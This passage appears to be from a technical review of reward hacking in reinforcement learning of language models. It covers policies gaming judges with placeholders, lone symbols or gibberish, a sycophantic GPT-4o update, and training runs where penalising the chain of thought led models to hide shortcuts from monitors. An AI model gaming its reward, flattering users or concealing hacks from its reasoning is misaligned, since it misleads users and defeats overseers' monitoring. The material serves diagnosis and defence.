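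A judge that scores every prompt creates an opportunity for such a strategy. Suppose a run produces 100,000 outputs. The policy gets 1,000 attempts at each kind of task if there are 100 kinds, but only ten if there are 10,000, so it has a hundredth as many chances to learn a trick that helps with only one kind. A closing phrase that always raises the judge's score can earn reward on all 100,000 outputs in either case. More variety should therefore favor exploiting flaws in a shared judge over flaws in the rubric for a single prompt. The study of leaky test suites described earlier fits this view, since training did not amplify bugs that helped only on particular tasks.

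Variety also favors honest skills that transfer, such as reading instructions carefully, so it need not make the policy worse overall. Even if a flaw raises the reward on every kind of prompt, the policy still has to discover it, as the tone bonus on VerInstruct shows. A mixed dataset could make it easier to discover. The policy might learn on medical questions that a reassuring closing raises its reward, then add one to its answers to other prompts, where it would never have discovered the bonus. Training one policy on both datasets with the tone bonus would test this.

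If the policy does carry the habit over, a developer who tests the judge separately on each kind of prompt could underestimate the risk. Using different judges for different prompts would reduce how much the policy gains from any one judge's quirks, but only if the other judges don't share them.

### Finding the onset from training logs

Because CHERRL provides a reference onset, the researchers could also test whether a detector finds it. Their Reward Hacking Detection Agent (RHDA) is a language model with tools for reading outputs, counting patterns and running Python code. It has access to the prompts, outputs, rubrics and total rewards from a run, but not the two judges' separate scores. It typically compares early and late outputs, forms a hypothesis about what changed, and narrows down when the change began.

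The researchers compared it with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on four models. They also tested a simpler monitor that reads three outputs, including the policy's reasoning, at each of 16 evenly spaced steps. The distances below are in training steps, summed over the six hacked runs.

| Detector | Distance from reference onset | Distance outside the interval | Runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
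| RHDA, Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 11 | 0 |
| RHDA, Qwen3.5-397B | 167 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 80 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet | 269 | 86 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Opus | 274 | 224 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Haiku | 420 | 329 | 0 |
| Monitor | 217 (three runs) | 172 (three runs) | 3 |
| Monitor that also sees rewards | 300 (three runs) | 255 (three runs) | 3 |

RHDA located the onsets best. Its better version had an average error of 20 steps and cost about five cents per run. The fairest comparison is with Claude Code on the same model, Qwen3.5-plus, because only the tools and procedure differ. Most of RHDA's advantage there comes from the lexical run on VerInstruct, where Claude Code was 104 steps late and RHDA was 16 steps late. Over the other five runs, Claude Code was slightly closer to the reference onsets, with a total error of 94 steps against RHDA's 104, though RHDA stayed closer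 to the intervals.

Finding when the hacking began requires comparing several points in training. In a development run with a different model, the agent looked mainly at the first and last checkpoints of the lexical VerInstruct run. It recognized the hacking but placed the onset at step 631, more than 500 steps late.

The test included only runs with hacking, so it did not measure the agent's false alarm rate. A developer would need that rate before stopping a training run on the agent's advice. The two runs where the policy ignored the bonus, and the runs without a bonus, would be natural controls.

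Finding the exploited stage also requires knowing what the policy exploited, but the researchers did not score whether the detectors identified this correctly. The detectors' descriptions suggest that RHDA was less reliable here. The Qwen3.5-397B version dated the onset of self-praise on HealthBench to within one step, but described the problem as a format template. It described the tone exploit as growing verbosity. A developer who trusted these descriptions might have added a penalty for length or formatting and left the real flaw in place. Claude Code with Sonnet was much worse at dating the onsets, but its descriptions match the planted feature in all six runs. For the tone run, it reported an added conversational closing and gave the exact reference onset.

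### Natural flaws are harder to separate

A planted bonus is simpler than the verifier errors that Mahmoud and colleagues found. No single phrase triggered those errors, and they depend on the content of an answer, whereas CHERRL's bonus is the same for good and bad answers. CHERRL's researchers can also subtract the bonus from R, but nobody can subtract a natural judge's flaw from its score.

The rubric judge also has natural flaws. If the policy exploits one, R and S rise together and the gap doesn't change. To check this judge, two of the researchers graded outputs from 24 steps. Their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average, which is small next to a bonus of 0.5. But an average over ordinary and hacked outputs could hide a consistent preference for one style, and the rubric judge is the same model as the bonus judge.

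The planted flaws are also large and familiar. A bonus of 0.5 is half the range of the rubric score, and most natural biases are probably smaller. The four features come from an existing list of judge biases, so a detector based on a recent language model may have learned about them in training. An exploit like the invented usage rule that fooled gpt-oss-120b would be a harder test.

Each run also had only one planted flaw, while natural flaws compete with one another. CHERRL's design allows several bonuses at once, so researchers could test the earlier calculation of which flaw the policy will mainly exploit at a given optimization pressure. They could plant a common feature with a small bonus and a rare one with a large bonus, then train at several strengths of the KL penalty. If the calculation is right, the policy should shift to exploiting the rare feature as the penalty weakens, provided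 the run is long enough for the policy to find it.

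## Judges that check other judges

Developers often add a second evaluator to catch a judge's natural mistakes. This evaluator is another stage in the chain, with its own inputs and errors. Developers have tried this with research ideas, mathematical proofs and short mathematical answers.

### A judge that supplied the missing answer

In *Debate as Reward*, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to propose research ideas. Each prompt is the question behind a recent machine learning paper, with no hint of the paper's solution. A judge based on gpt-oss-120b compares the policy's idea with the paper's abstract and returns 1 if the core method matches and 0 otherwise. They chose this comparison because language models recognize similarity more reliably than novelty.

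During training, the average reward stayed near zero for six epochs, or passes through the data, then rose sharply and was close to 1.0 by epoch 11. But the policy had stopped proposing ideas and was writing a placeholder such as "... your answer here ..." instead. The judge, which had the research question and the real abstract, wrote the missing idea in its own reasoning, found that it matched the abstract and returned a 1. Salimi and colleagues discovered this by reading outputs that had earned the full reward, since the reward curve alone suggested that the policy had learned a hard task.

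The training setup made such an exploit likely to spread. Under GRPO, a prompt on which all eight outputs score 0 provides no training signal. Once placeholders began to earn reward, they probably supplied most of the signal. The published settings include no KL penalty, so the policy was not penalized for moving away from its starting behavior. The first placeholders may have come from the policy's published instructions, which contain a template with a bracketed placeholder where the idea should go.

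The judge is the exploited stage, because a judge that assessed only the policy's own text would have returned 0. The underlying fault is that the judge, gpt-oss-120b, had the paper's abstract when it worked out what the policy had proposed, so it could take the missing idea from the same text it was about to compare it with. Without the abstract, it might still have supplied an idea, but that idea would have matched the paper much less often. The developers can't simply remove the abstract, because the judge needs it for the comparison, but a model doesn't need it to work out what the policy has proposed.

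### Hiding the answer from the reader

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, published in May 2026, separates these two tasks for questions about images. If a criterion concerns a checkable value, such as a time or a number, an extractor takes the value from the response without seeing the correct one, and a program compares the two. Other criteria go to a judge that sees a reference text. Neither model sees the image, because a model that did might work out the answer itself and credit the response with it.

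The researchers tested this restriction on 1,000 ordinary responses and 1,000 defective ones that language models wrote for the test. The last three columns show how often different kinds of defective response received undeserved credit.

| Evidence available | Accuracy, ordinary responses | No final answer | Plausible but wrong | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | 95.0% | 11.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
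| Image added | 94.9% | 14.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
| Unrestricted | 94.6% | 15.7% | 7.5% | 22.4% |

The responses without a final answer most resemble Salimi and colleagues' placeholders. Restricting the evidence removed about a quarter of the undeserved credit they received, but hardly changed accuracy on ordinary responses. A developer who tested only ordinary responses would have missed most of the benefit.

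The restriction helped most where a program could check the value. For those criteria, undeserved credit for responses without a final answer fell from 15.9% to 10.5%. For the criteria that need a judge, it fell only from 15.4% to 13.9%, and the judge still sees the reference text. Matching a research idea to an abstract also needs a judge, but a developer could still split the task between two models. One would list the components of the policy's idea without seeing the abstract, which would give an empty list for a placeholder, and the other would compare the list with the abstract.

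The audit measured how much false credit was available on constructed responses. It did not compare training runs with and without the restriction, so it doesn't show how much of that credit a policy would learn to obtain.

### What perfect precision proves

Salimi and colleagues still showed the judge the abstract and changed its instructions and structure instead. In their final design, two Analysts break the abstract and the idea into methodological components, compare them and respond to each other's assessments. An Evaluator reads the debate and decides the reward. All three are copies of gpt-oss-120b and receive the abstract. The Analysts are instructed not to create an idea themselves if the policy has submitted a placeholder.

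That instruction addresses the known exploit, but it may not stop a milder version in which the policy writes a vague idea and the judge reads the abstract's details into it. Salimi and colleagues saw vague, generic ideas among the other forms of reward hacking. The Evaluator is also instructed to accept an idea if some of the main parts match and others differ.

Researchers compared more than 50 judge prompts on 177 ideas collected from several training runs, including some hacked outputs. Seven experts labeled each idea, and each judge scored the full set five times. Precision, the share of ideas accepted by the judge that the experts also accepted, was 0.85 for a single call to the judge, 0.906 for a version with one Analyst, and 1.00 for the final panel.

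The published accuracy figures imply that about 55 of the 177 ideas were good. This makes it possible to estimate how many ideas each judge accepted in an average run:

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Good ideas accepted (of about 55) | Bad ideas accepted (of about 122) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-embedding similarity | 0.58 | 0.69 | 38 | 27 |
| Single call | 0.85 | 0.49 | 27 | 5 |
| Simulated peer review of novelty | 0.90 | 0.42 | 23 | 3 |
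| Final panel | 1.00 | 0.30 | 17 | 0 |

The improvement from 0.85 to 1.00 therefore comes from about five fewer wrong acceptances, and the final panel also accepted about ten fewer good ideas. The final panel made no errors in its 17 acceptances, but its true share of wrong acceptances could still be as high as 16% (95% confidence bound). Repeating the test five times doesn't reduce this uncertainty much, because every run used the same ideas.

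The component ablations started from an earlier panel with four roles: a Moderator, an Analyst, a Critic and an Evaluator.

| Panel | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Four roles, without the Analyst | 0.780 | – |
| Four roles, without the Critic | 0.897 | 0.322 |
| Four roles, without the Moderator | 0.977 | 0.205 |
| Four roles, without the Evaluator | 1.00 | 0.033 |
| Two Analysts and an Evaluator (final) | 1.00 | 0.300 |
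| Three Analysts and an Evaluator | 0.962 | 0.372 |

Without the Evaluator, the panel also had perfect precision, but it accepted only about two good ideas, so perfect precision alone is easy to achieve. Precision was 1.00 with two, four or six Analysts but 0.962 with three. This dip is probably chance, because it amounts to less than one wrong acceptance per run and a fourth Analyst seems unlikely to remove errors that a third introduces. The drop without an Analyst is larger and fits the explanation that the panel needs a member to break the idea into parts before comparing it.

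Using the same test set to choose a judge and to estimate its precision also makes the judge look better than it is. If 50 prompts each wrongly accepted 2% of bad ideas in general, each would have an 8.5% chance of accepting none of these 122. About four would then score perfectly by luck if their errors were independent. Prompts for the same model make overlapping errors, which changes the odds but doesn't remove the bias. To estimate the judge's precision fairly, Salimi and colleagues would need new ideas that had played no part in choosing it.

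Even a fair estimate would apply only to ideas like those in the test set. The hacked outputs in the set came from policies trained against earlier judges, so the test shows that the final panel resists the exploits those policies found. Training against the final panel will reward a policy for any new exploits it finds. In a better test, experts would label a fresh sample of rewarded ideas at several points in that policy's training.

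Some evidence of this kind comes from the end of training. On 30 open research questions, experts rated the trained policy's ideas 3.43 out of 5 for novelty and 3.38 for effectiveness, compared with 2.83 and 2.93 for the original model, so the policy evidently wasn't writing placeholders. Its feasibility rating was slightly lower. But the policy wrote ten ideas per question and picked the one it rated most novel, so the experts' ratings don't show how much of the gain came from training.

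Salimi and colleagues accepted the panel's low recall because they considered false positives more dangerous. The single-call judge scores higher on Youden's index, at about 0.45 compared with 0.30 for the panel. Their choice makes sense only because a policy can learn to trigger a judge's errors. If the errors were random, using the panel would have slowed training for no benefit. Recall this low needn't prevent learning, since Rad and colleagues' policy improved against a simulated checker with the same recall.

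### Correct scores for invented faults

The reward used to train DeepSeek's proof verifier had a flaw. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, November 2025) describes how the verifier was trained to check proofs written in ordinary mathematical language. The verifier lists the faults it finds in a proof and assigns a score of 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors, or 0 for one with a fatal flaw. Another model then learns to write proofs that the verifier scores highly.

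The verifier is itself a policy while it trains. Its first reward was R_format · R_score, where R_format is 1 if the output has the required form and

R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

Here s′ is the verifier's score and s is a mathematician's score. Suppose a proof fails because its fifth step divides by zero. A verifier that objects instead to the second step, which is sound, and gives a score of 0 still earns the full reward. The fault is in the combining rule, which leaves out the verifier's reasons. The mathematician's score is correct, and the formula compares the two scores correctly.

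Shao and colleagues call this a critical vulnerability, but they don't report how often the verifier invented faults or whether training made this more common. The first reward neither penalized invented faults nor favored them over real ones.

To repair the reward, mathematicians graded a set of the verifier's analyses, and Shao and colleagues used these grades to train a meta-verifier. It checks whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the score. The verifier's new reward was

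R = R_format · R_score · R_meta

where R_meta is the meta-verifier's grade. Because the terms multiply, a correct score for an entirely invented fault now earns nothing if the meta-verifier notices.

On held-out proofs, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores remained as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier assigned these quality grades, and the verifier had just been trained to raise them. The optimization worked, but the grades would also have risen if the verifier had learned to convince the meta-verifier of invented faults. Shao and colleagues also trained the verifier on the meta-verification data so that one model could do both jobs, which makes shared blind spots more likely. To settle whether the analyses had improved, mathematicians could have graded examples from before and after the training without knowing which were which.

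Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide some independent evidence in *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* that the problem DeepSeek identified is common. They collected 888 proofs written by language models and had experts mark the errors. They had models check these proofs and scored each model in two ways, first on its verdicts alone and then on its verdicts and reasons together. Across 11 models, the share of invalid proofs correctly rejected fell by an average of 12.3 percentage points when the reasons counted. For GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting, it fell from 73.3% to 55.1%, so about a quarter of its correct rejections came with wrong or incomplete reasons.

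They also ran the comparison that DeepSeek's report lacks. They trained two versions of a 35-billion-parameter verifier, one rewarded only for its verdict and the other for its reasons as well. On 94 held-out proofs, the first version rejected 67.3% of the invalid proofs and the second 72.1%, while both accepted about 66% of the valid ones. This test compared only the verdicts with the experts' labels, so it avoids the circularity in DeepSeek's measurement. But the difference in rejections amounts to at most four or five proofs.

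Kong and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, which had also completed the placeholders, to check the verifiers' reasons. When it checked proofs unaided, it accepted 61% of the invalid ones. When it instead compared a verifier's analysis with the experts' annotations, it agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time. Having the answer can therefore make a weak judge reliable on ordinary outputs. But a verifier trained against such a judge might learn to write vague analyses whose gaps the judge fills in from the annotations, and the 96.7% figure doesn't rule this out.

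Rewarding a verifier for its reasons can also make it accept too often. Suppose it assigns a proof a 60% chance of deserving 0 and a 40% chance of deserving 1, but can't find a fault. Under DeepSeek's first reward, the expected reward is 0.6 for scoring the proof 0 and 0.4 for scoring it 1. If the meta-verifier gives invented faults an average grade of 0.3 and clean acceptances a 1, the expected reward for rejection falls to 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, while acceptance stays at 0.4. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026), which applies meta-verification to images, requires an explanation only for negative decisions and may create the same incentive. In Kong and colleagues' experiment, however, the verifier rewarded for its reasons rejected more invalid proofs, so this effect was absent or too weak to matter.

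### When the checkers supply the labels

DeepSeek also used its verifier in the reward for the model that writes proofs. That model writes a proof and then a critique of it, with a score. If both have the right format, the reward is

R = 0.76 · R_Y + 0.24 · R_Z

where R_Y is the verifier's score for the proof. R_Z is R_score · R_meta for the critique, with the verifier's score taking the place of the mathematician's. A policy that submits a worthless proof and admits it can earn 0.24, while one that claims the same proof is complete earns nothing, provided the verifier scores the proof 0.

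If the verifier misses a fault and gives a flawed proof a 1, a policy that also claims the proof is complete can earn the full 1.0. A policy that knows about the fault and scores its own proof 0 earns only 0.76. The second term therefore rewards agreement with the verifier, which matches honesty only when the verifier is right.

In the last two rounds of training, the verifier and meta-verifier also replaced the mathematicians who labeled new proofs. The system generated several analyses of each proof, and the meta-verifier checked those that reported a fault. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score passed this check, the proof received that score. If the meta-verifier confirmed none of the reported faults, the proof received a 1. Shao and colleagues discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts.

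A second check can prevent most false rejections while letting through only a few more flawed proofs. Suppose each analysis finds a real flaw 30% of the time and invents one in a sound proof 5% of the time. If one objection out of eight analyses is enough to reject a proof, the system misses 6% of flawed proofs and rejects 34% of sound ones. If a meta-verifier then confirms 90% of real flaws and 10% of invented ones, and only confirmed objections count, the system misses 8% of flawed proofs and rejects 4% of sound ones.

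These figures assume independent errors, but in Kong and colleagues' results the errors were far from independent. Their verifier checks each proof eight times and accepts it only if every check does. A single check accepted 81.4% of valid proofs, so eight independent checks would all accept a valid proof only 19% of the time. The actual checks did so 79.4% of the time. Eight independent checks would also have caught nearly every invalid proof, but the actual checks missed 15%. Most errors evidently recur whenever the same model checks the same proof. A policy can learn to exploit these errors, and if the checkers also label the next verifier's training data, that verifier learns to repeat them.

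Shao and colleagues report that quality checks found the automatic labels consistent with expert judgment, but give no figures. Their competition results are stronger evidence for the system as a whole. Mathematicians graded the final model's proofs, which solved five of six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. A policy that had mainly learned to fool its verifier would not have scored this well. But these results came from a search that used many proofs and repeated checks per problem, and they don't isolate the effect of the meta-verifier.

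### A model that judges what the rules reject

A program that checks short mathematical answers sometimes rejects a correct one written in an unfamiliar form, such as 45° instead of π/4. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that three common rule-based verifiers were right more than 99% of the time when they accepted an answer, but rejected 14% of correct answers on average. They therefore added a language model that judges only the answers the rules reject. Since either stage can accept an answer, the model can recover correct answers but can't remove the rules' false positives.

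They used this pair of verifiers to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on three datasets. The first two columns below show averages over six mathematics benchmarks, and the third shows results on a test of graduate-level science questions. Each figure comes from its run's best checkpoint.

| Model that judges rejected answers | DeepscaleR | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
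| None, rules only | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 57.3 | – | – |
| The same model, fine-tuned as a verifier | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |
| General-verifier, 1.5B | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |

Adding an off-the-shelf model improved the result by 2.3 points. Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned that model to judge answers better. On a fixed test set of answers that the rules had rejected, its precision rose from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62. As with the distilled judges, these scores predicted training results poorly. After about 450 steps on DeepscaleR, the training reward rose quickly while the reward from GPT-4o, the reference judge, fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol such as "{" or with long stretches of gibberish.

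The unearned reward must have come from the model, because the rules accept almost no wrong answers and would not accept a lone bracket. The run with rules alone confirms this, since its reward stayed close to GPT-4o's. GPT-4o is a suitable reference for this exploit because it had the correct answers, agreed closely with human annotators on ordinary responses, and only had to reject text that contained no answer.

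Measuring the two stages together would have hidden the weakness. On DeepscaleR, 98.3% of the answers accepted by the rules and the fine-tuned model combined were correct, but of the answers the rules rejected and the model accepted, only 69% were. The combined figure mostly reflects the accuracy of the rules, which handle the easy cases, while the policy exploited the model.

The same thing happened on the other two datasets. On WebInstruct-Verified, the rewards diverged after only about 200 steps. The rules recognize only 47% of correct answers there, so the model determines more of the rewards, which may be why the policy found the exploit sooner. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025), which combines rule-based verification with a reward model's scores, also reports that rapid reward gains on hard-to-verify problems came from reward hacking, and that accuracy then collapsed.

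It's less clear why the policy exploited the fine-tuned model and not the original one. Huang and colleagues tested both with constructed attacks on 471 problems. Empty symbols fooled the fine-tuned model 29.5% of the time and the original 23.6%, but gibberish fooled the original more often, 20.8% of the time compared with 10.6%. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policies weren't strong enough to exploit the original model, but the same starting policy did exploit the fine-tuned one. As in *Which Loopholes Get Found*, the averages may also hide a single string that the verifier reliably accepts, and a policy can exploit the verifier with that string alone.

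Another verifier, xVerify, resisted nearly all the attacks. It gives its verdict without reasoning first, and the best attack in the main comparison fooled its 3-billion-parameter version only 1.1% of the time. When Huang and colleagues trained a policy with xVerify on DeepscaleR, the training reward and GPT-4o's reward never differed by more than 0.004. They recommend verifiers that answer directly because written reasoning gives an attacker more to influence. The placeholder exploit fits this explanation, since the judge completed the policy's idea in its reasoning.

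Liu and colleagues found the opposite in open-ended tasks, where policies quickly exploited judges that didn't reason. The task may explain the difference, since a verifier with the correct answer to a short problem has little to work out, while a judge of an essay has to decide what a good one would contain. But xVerify also had different training data from the model that the policy exploited, so the comparison doesn't show that xVerify was safer because it didn't reason. A direct test would fine-tune one base model twice on the same labels, with and without reasoning, and then train a policy against each version.

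## Two faults in production training

In most of the experiments above, researchers could change one part and repeat the run. Developers of commercial models combine more signals in a single run and publish less about them, but OpenAI and Google have each described a fault and traced it to one part of a training signal. OpenAI blamed the balance between its reward signals for an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. Google found that a penalty covered text it should have ignored. The mistake occurred in a small run that didn't contribute to any production model, but the same kind of mistake has affected released models at other companies.

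### An update that flattered users

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this tendency to please sycophancy. Three days later, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

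OpenAI trains these updates on several reward signals, each with its own weight. It chooses the signals by considering whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give answers in ChatGPT. Users don't rate the outputs a policy produces during training, so a reward model trained on earlier ratings presumably predicted their ratings, but OpenAI doesn't describe this stage.

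The company believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It adds that user ratings sometimes favor agreeable answers, which probably amplified the shift.

A signal can lose influence even if nobody lowers its weight. OpenAI doesn't name its training algorithm, but suppose it divides rewards by their standard deviation within a group, as GRPO does. If only the primary signal varies, with a standard deviation of 0.2, an answer that scores 0.2 above average is one standard deviation ahead. Adding an independent signal with a standard deviation of 0.3 raises the total standard deviation to √(0.2² + 0.3²), or 0.36. The same lead is now only 0.55 standard deviations, so the primary signal has lost almost half its influence.

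### What OpenAI tested and what it inferred

The update also included changes involving fresher data and ChatGPT's memory of its users. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early view was that each may have contributed to the sycophancy when combined with the others.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a frank answer earns 0.20 more reward than a flattering one, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.08. Any one change alone leaves a lead of 0.12, so testing each separately would reveal no problem. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.04. Removing any one of the three would put the frank answer ahead again, so if the developer ablated only one change, that change would seem to be the sole cause.

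OpenAI doesn't report training the update again without the new signal, or with more weight on the primary one. Restoring the old model shows only that something in the update caused the problem. OpenAI infers what that was, and marks the inference with phrases such as "we believe". Ratings are the only new reward signal it names, and it doesn't explain how memory or fresher data would weaken an existing signal. Either change could have made the model more agreeable in some other way. OpenAI did see memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

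OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from earlier that week, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. The company planned to change how it collected and used feedback, giving heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That would repair the feedback signal, while giving the primary signal more weight would repair the combining rule. The two accounts suggest different repairs, but they are compatible because either repair might have prevented the sycophancy.

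The accounts also leave it unclear how new the use of ratings in training was. The shorter one describes them as a regular part of how OpenAI teaches its models, and the longer one calls them an additional reward signal in this update. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee whose reaction appears in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought this update was the first to use such a reward. Lowe considered any use of thumbs-up data risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

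### Why the checks missed it

OpenAI's automated evaluations before launch generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the evaluations required for launch measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec discourages it and the company had discussed the risk for some time. Its safety evaluations mostly concerned harm by malicious users.

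Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its changed tone and style, though the hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model anyway because users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call".

The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault because OpenAI's metrics for such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that the new reward signal used. A policy that had learned to earn thumbs-ups would do well on that metric even if its answers had not improved. Liu and colleagues' policies likewise scored well with a reference judge that shared the training judge's weakness. The expert testers' impressions were vague and came from few people, but they were a more independent check because they had not been part of the reward.

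After the rollback, OpenAI added sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and committed to blocking launches over behavior problems, even when the evidence is qualitative. These measures should help OpenAI catch a sycophantic model before release, but they don't identify which reward signal caused the sycophancy.

### A penalty that covered the model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this chain of thought for signs of misbehavior. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Anca Dragan and Raluca Ada Popa, Google, 2026) describes what happened when a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered this reasoning. A shortcut here is a form of reward hacking, such as writing a program that recognizes the test cases instead of solving the problem.

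Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent over the course of training, while features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% increase applies to hacks themselves, a run that began with 100 hacks would have ended with 126 in the same number of outputs. Silent hacks would have risen from 11 to 46, and hacks that the model mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80. That is a drop of only about 10%, far less than the 61% fall in hacking-related terms, probably because the policy often still mentioned a hack but used fewer such terms. A monitor that counts suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while the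 number of hacks rose.

The incentive behind this is easy to reproduce with invented numbers. Suppose an honest attempt succeeds half the time and earns 1 when it does, while a shortcut always earns 1. A judge subtracts 0.5 whenever it detects a shortcut. It detects 90% of those that the reasoning admits, but only 40% when it has to recognize them from the solution. The average rewards are then:

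| What the policy does | Judge sees reasoning and solution | Judge sees only the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Shortcut mentioned in the reasoning | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Shortcut not mentioned | 0.80 | 0.80 |

When the judge sees only the solution, the policy gains nothing by leaving a shortcut out of its reasoning. Shortcuts still earn more reward than honest work because this judge misses most of them, but a separate monitor can find them in the reasoning. When the judge also sees the reasoning, leaving the shortcut out increases the reward by 0.25.

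The judge in this example makes the same kind of decision in both columns, and the penalty is the same size. The fault is in the connection between stages, which determines what text the judge receives. Testing the judge alone wouldn't reveal this fault, because the judge would correctly flag 90% of labeled examples of reasoning that admits a shortcut. Raising that rate to 100% would make the incentive worse, since an admitted shortcut would then earn 0.50 and an unadmitted one would still earn 0.80.

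An ordinary swap test could miss the fault too, because a stronger judge in the same position would also receive the reasoning and penalize admissions. To expose the fault, researchers would have to keep the same judge and score the same outputs with the reasoning removed. Admitted shortcuts would then lose less reward than before, while unadmitted ones would score the same.

### How strong each diagnosis is

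Google compared this run with a similar one that had no access to the model's thoughts, a comparison that OpenAI's account lacks. Hacking-related language stayed roughly constant throughout the second run, which is good evidence that the misdirected penalty caused the decline in the first. Without this comparison, the decline might have had an unrelated cause, such as the policy learning to write shorter reasoning. The comparison matters because a connection can be faulty without causing the problem, as with the extractor's input in KnowRL.

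The comparison supports only part of the story because, in the passage Cheng quotes, it covers only how often the model wrote about hacking. The 26% increase in hacking features might have happened without the misdirected penalty, since policies often learn more shortcuts as training continues. Google also calls the two runs comparable rather than identical, so they may differ in other ways.

A small run also may not predict what a larger model would do. A policy can hide a shortcut only if it can take it without mentioning it in its reasoning, and models differ in how well they control what they write there. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, has more of this control than any current model, according to a benchmark created after the model's release.

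The two cases compare as follows:

| | GPT-4o update | Gemini training run |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected fault | Balance between reward signals | Text that the penalty covered |
| Evidence of a problem | Behavior after release | Counts of hacks and hacking-related terms during training |
| Comparison | Previous model, without any of the update's changes | Similar run without access to the reasoning |
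| What the comparison supports | Something in the update caused the sycophancy | The penalty reduced talk of hacking |

An outside reader can check very little of either diagnosis. Checking the GPT-4o diagnosis would require the weights given to the reward signals and a measure of sycophancy for versions trained with different combinations of the changes. OpenAI published neither. Google's diagnosis is more specific, but confirming the 36.4% would require the run's outputs and the rule for deciding which solutions were hacks. That rule matters more here than in most measurements because the reasoning, by definition, doesn't reveal a silent hack. If the rule detected some kinds of hack better than others, a change in the mix of hacks could change the silent share.

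### The same mistake in released models

Anthropic, like Google, had a fault in production training. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, reports that Anthropic exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function while training Claude Mythos. The error also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. Redwood Research warns that if developers use such a model's reasoning to start training the next one, the new model might inherit the habit of leaving things out of its reasoning.

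Partial exposure weakens the incentive. If 8% of outputs, chosen at random, had been exposed to the penalty in the invented example, silence would have been worth 0.02 on average instead of 0.25. At β = 0.1, the formula for the optimal policy would then multiply the ratio of silent to admitted shortcuts by 1.2, compared with 12 under full exposure. In Google's run, the ratio grew by a factor of about 4.5. But the average is misleading if the exposed outputs all come from one kind of task, because a policy could learn to hide its shortcuts on that task and might then do the same on others.

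OpenAI made the same mistake of grading the reasoning. After investigating, it concluded that this was unlikely to have made the affected models substantially harder to monitor. This is consistent with Google's result, because a penalty aimed at shortcuts directly encourages a policy to stop mentioning them, while other kinds of reward may have little to do with whether its reasoning mentions them.

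Outsiders did assess OpenAI's evidence in this case. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examined an early draft of OpenAI's report and found that the evidence removed about 80% of the additional concern the incident would otherwise have caused. Outsiders could have reviewed the GPT-4o diagnosis in a similar way if OpenAI had retrained the model without the new signal and shared the results.

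## Tests for locating the exploited stage

Training again without a suspected signal, as OpenAI could have done for GPT-4o, costs a full run for every suspect. Cheaper tests on outputs that the policy has already written can shorten the list first. An engineer could work through them in this order:

1. **Log every stage.** Choose a fixed set of prompts and save what each stage receives and returns at regular checkpoints, including one from before training. Save failed calls and default values too.
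2. **Find where the scores part.** Have a reference judge score the same outputs, and note the checkpoints, prompts and criteria where the training score rises and the reference score doesn't. Mahmoud and colleagues' exploitation rate and self-internalization gap can help to date the split.
3. **Swap stages.** Rescore outputs from before and after the split with one stage replaced at a time, then with several replaced together.
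4. **Read samples.** Start with the outputs whose reward changed most in the swaps. Then read some high-scoring outputs whose reward didn't change, in case the replacement has the same flaw.
5. **Retrain.** Change the suspected stage, train again from the same starting point, and repeat the first four steps on the new outputs.

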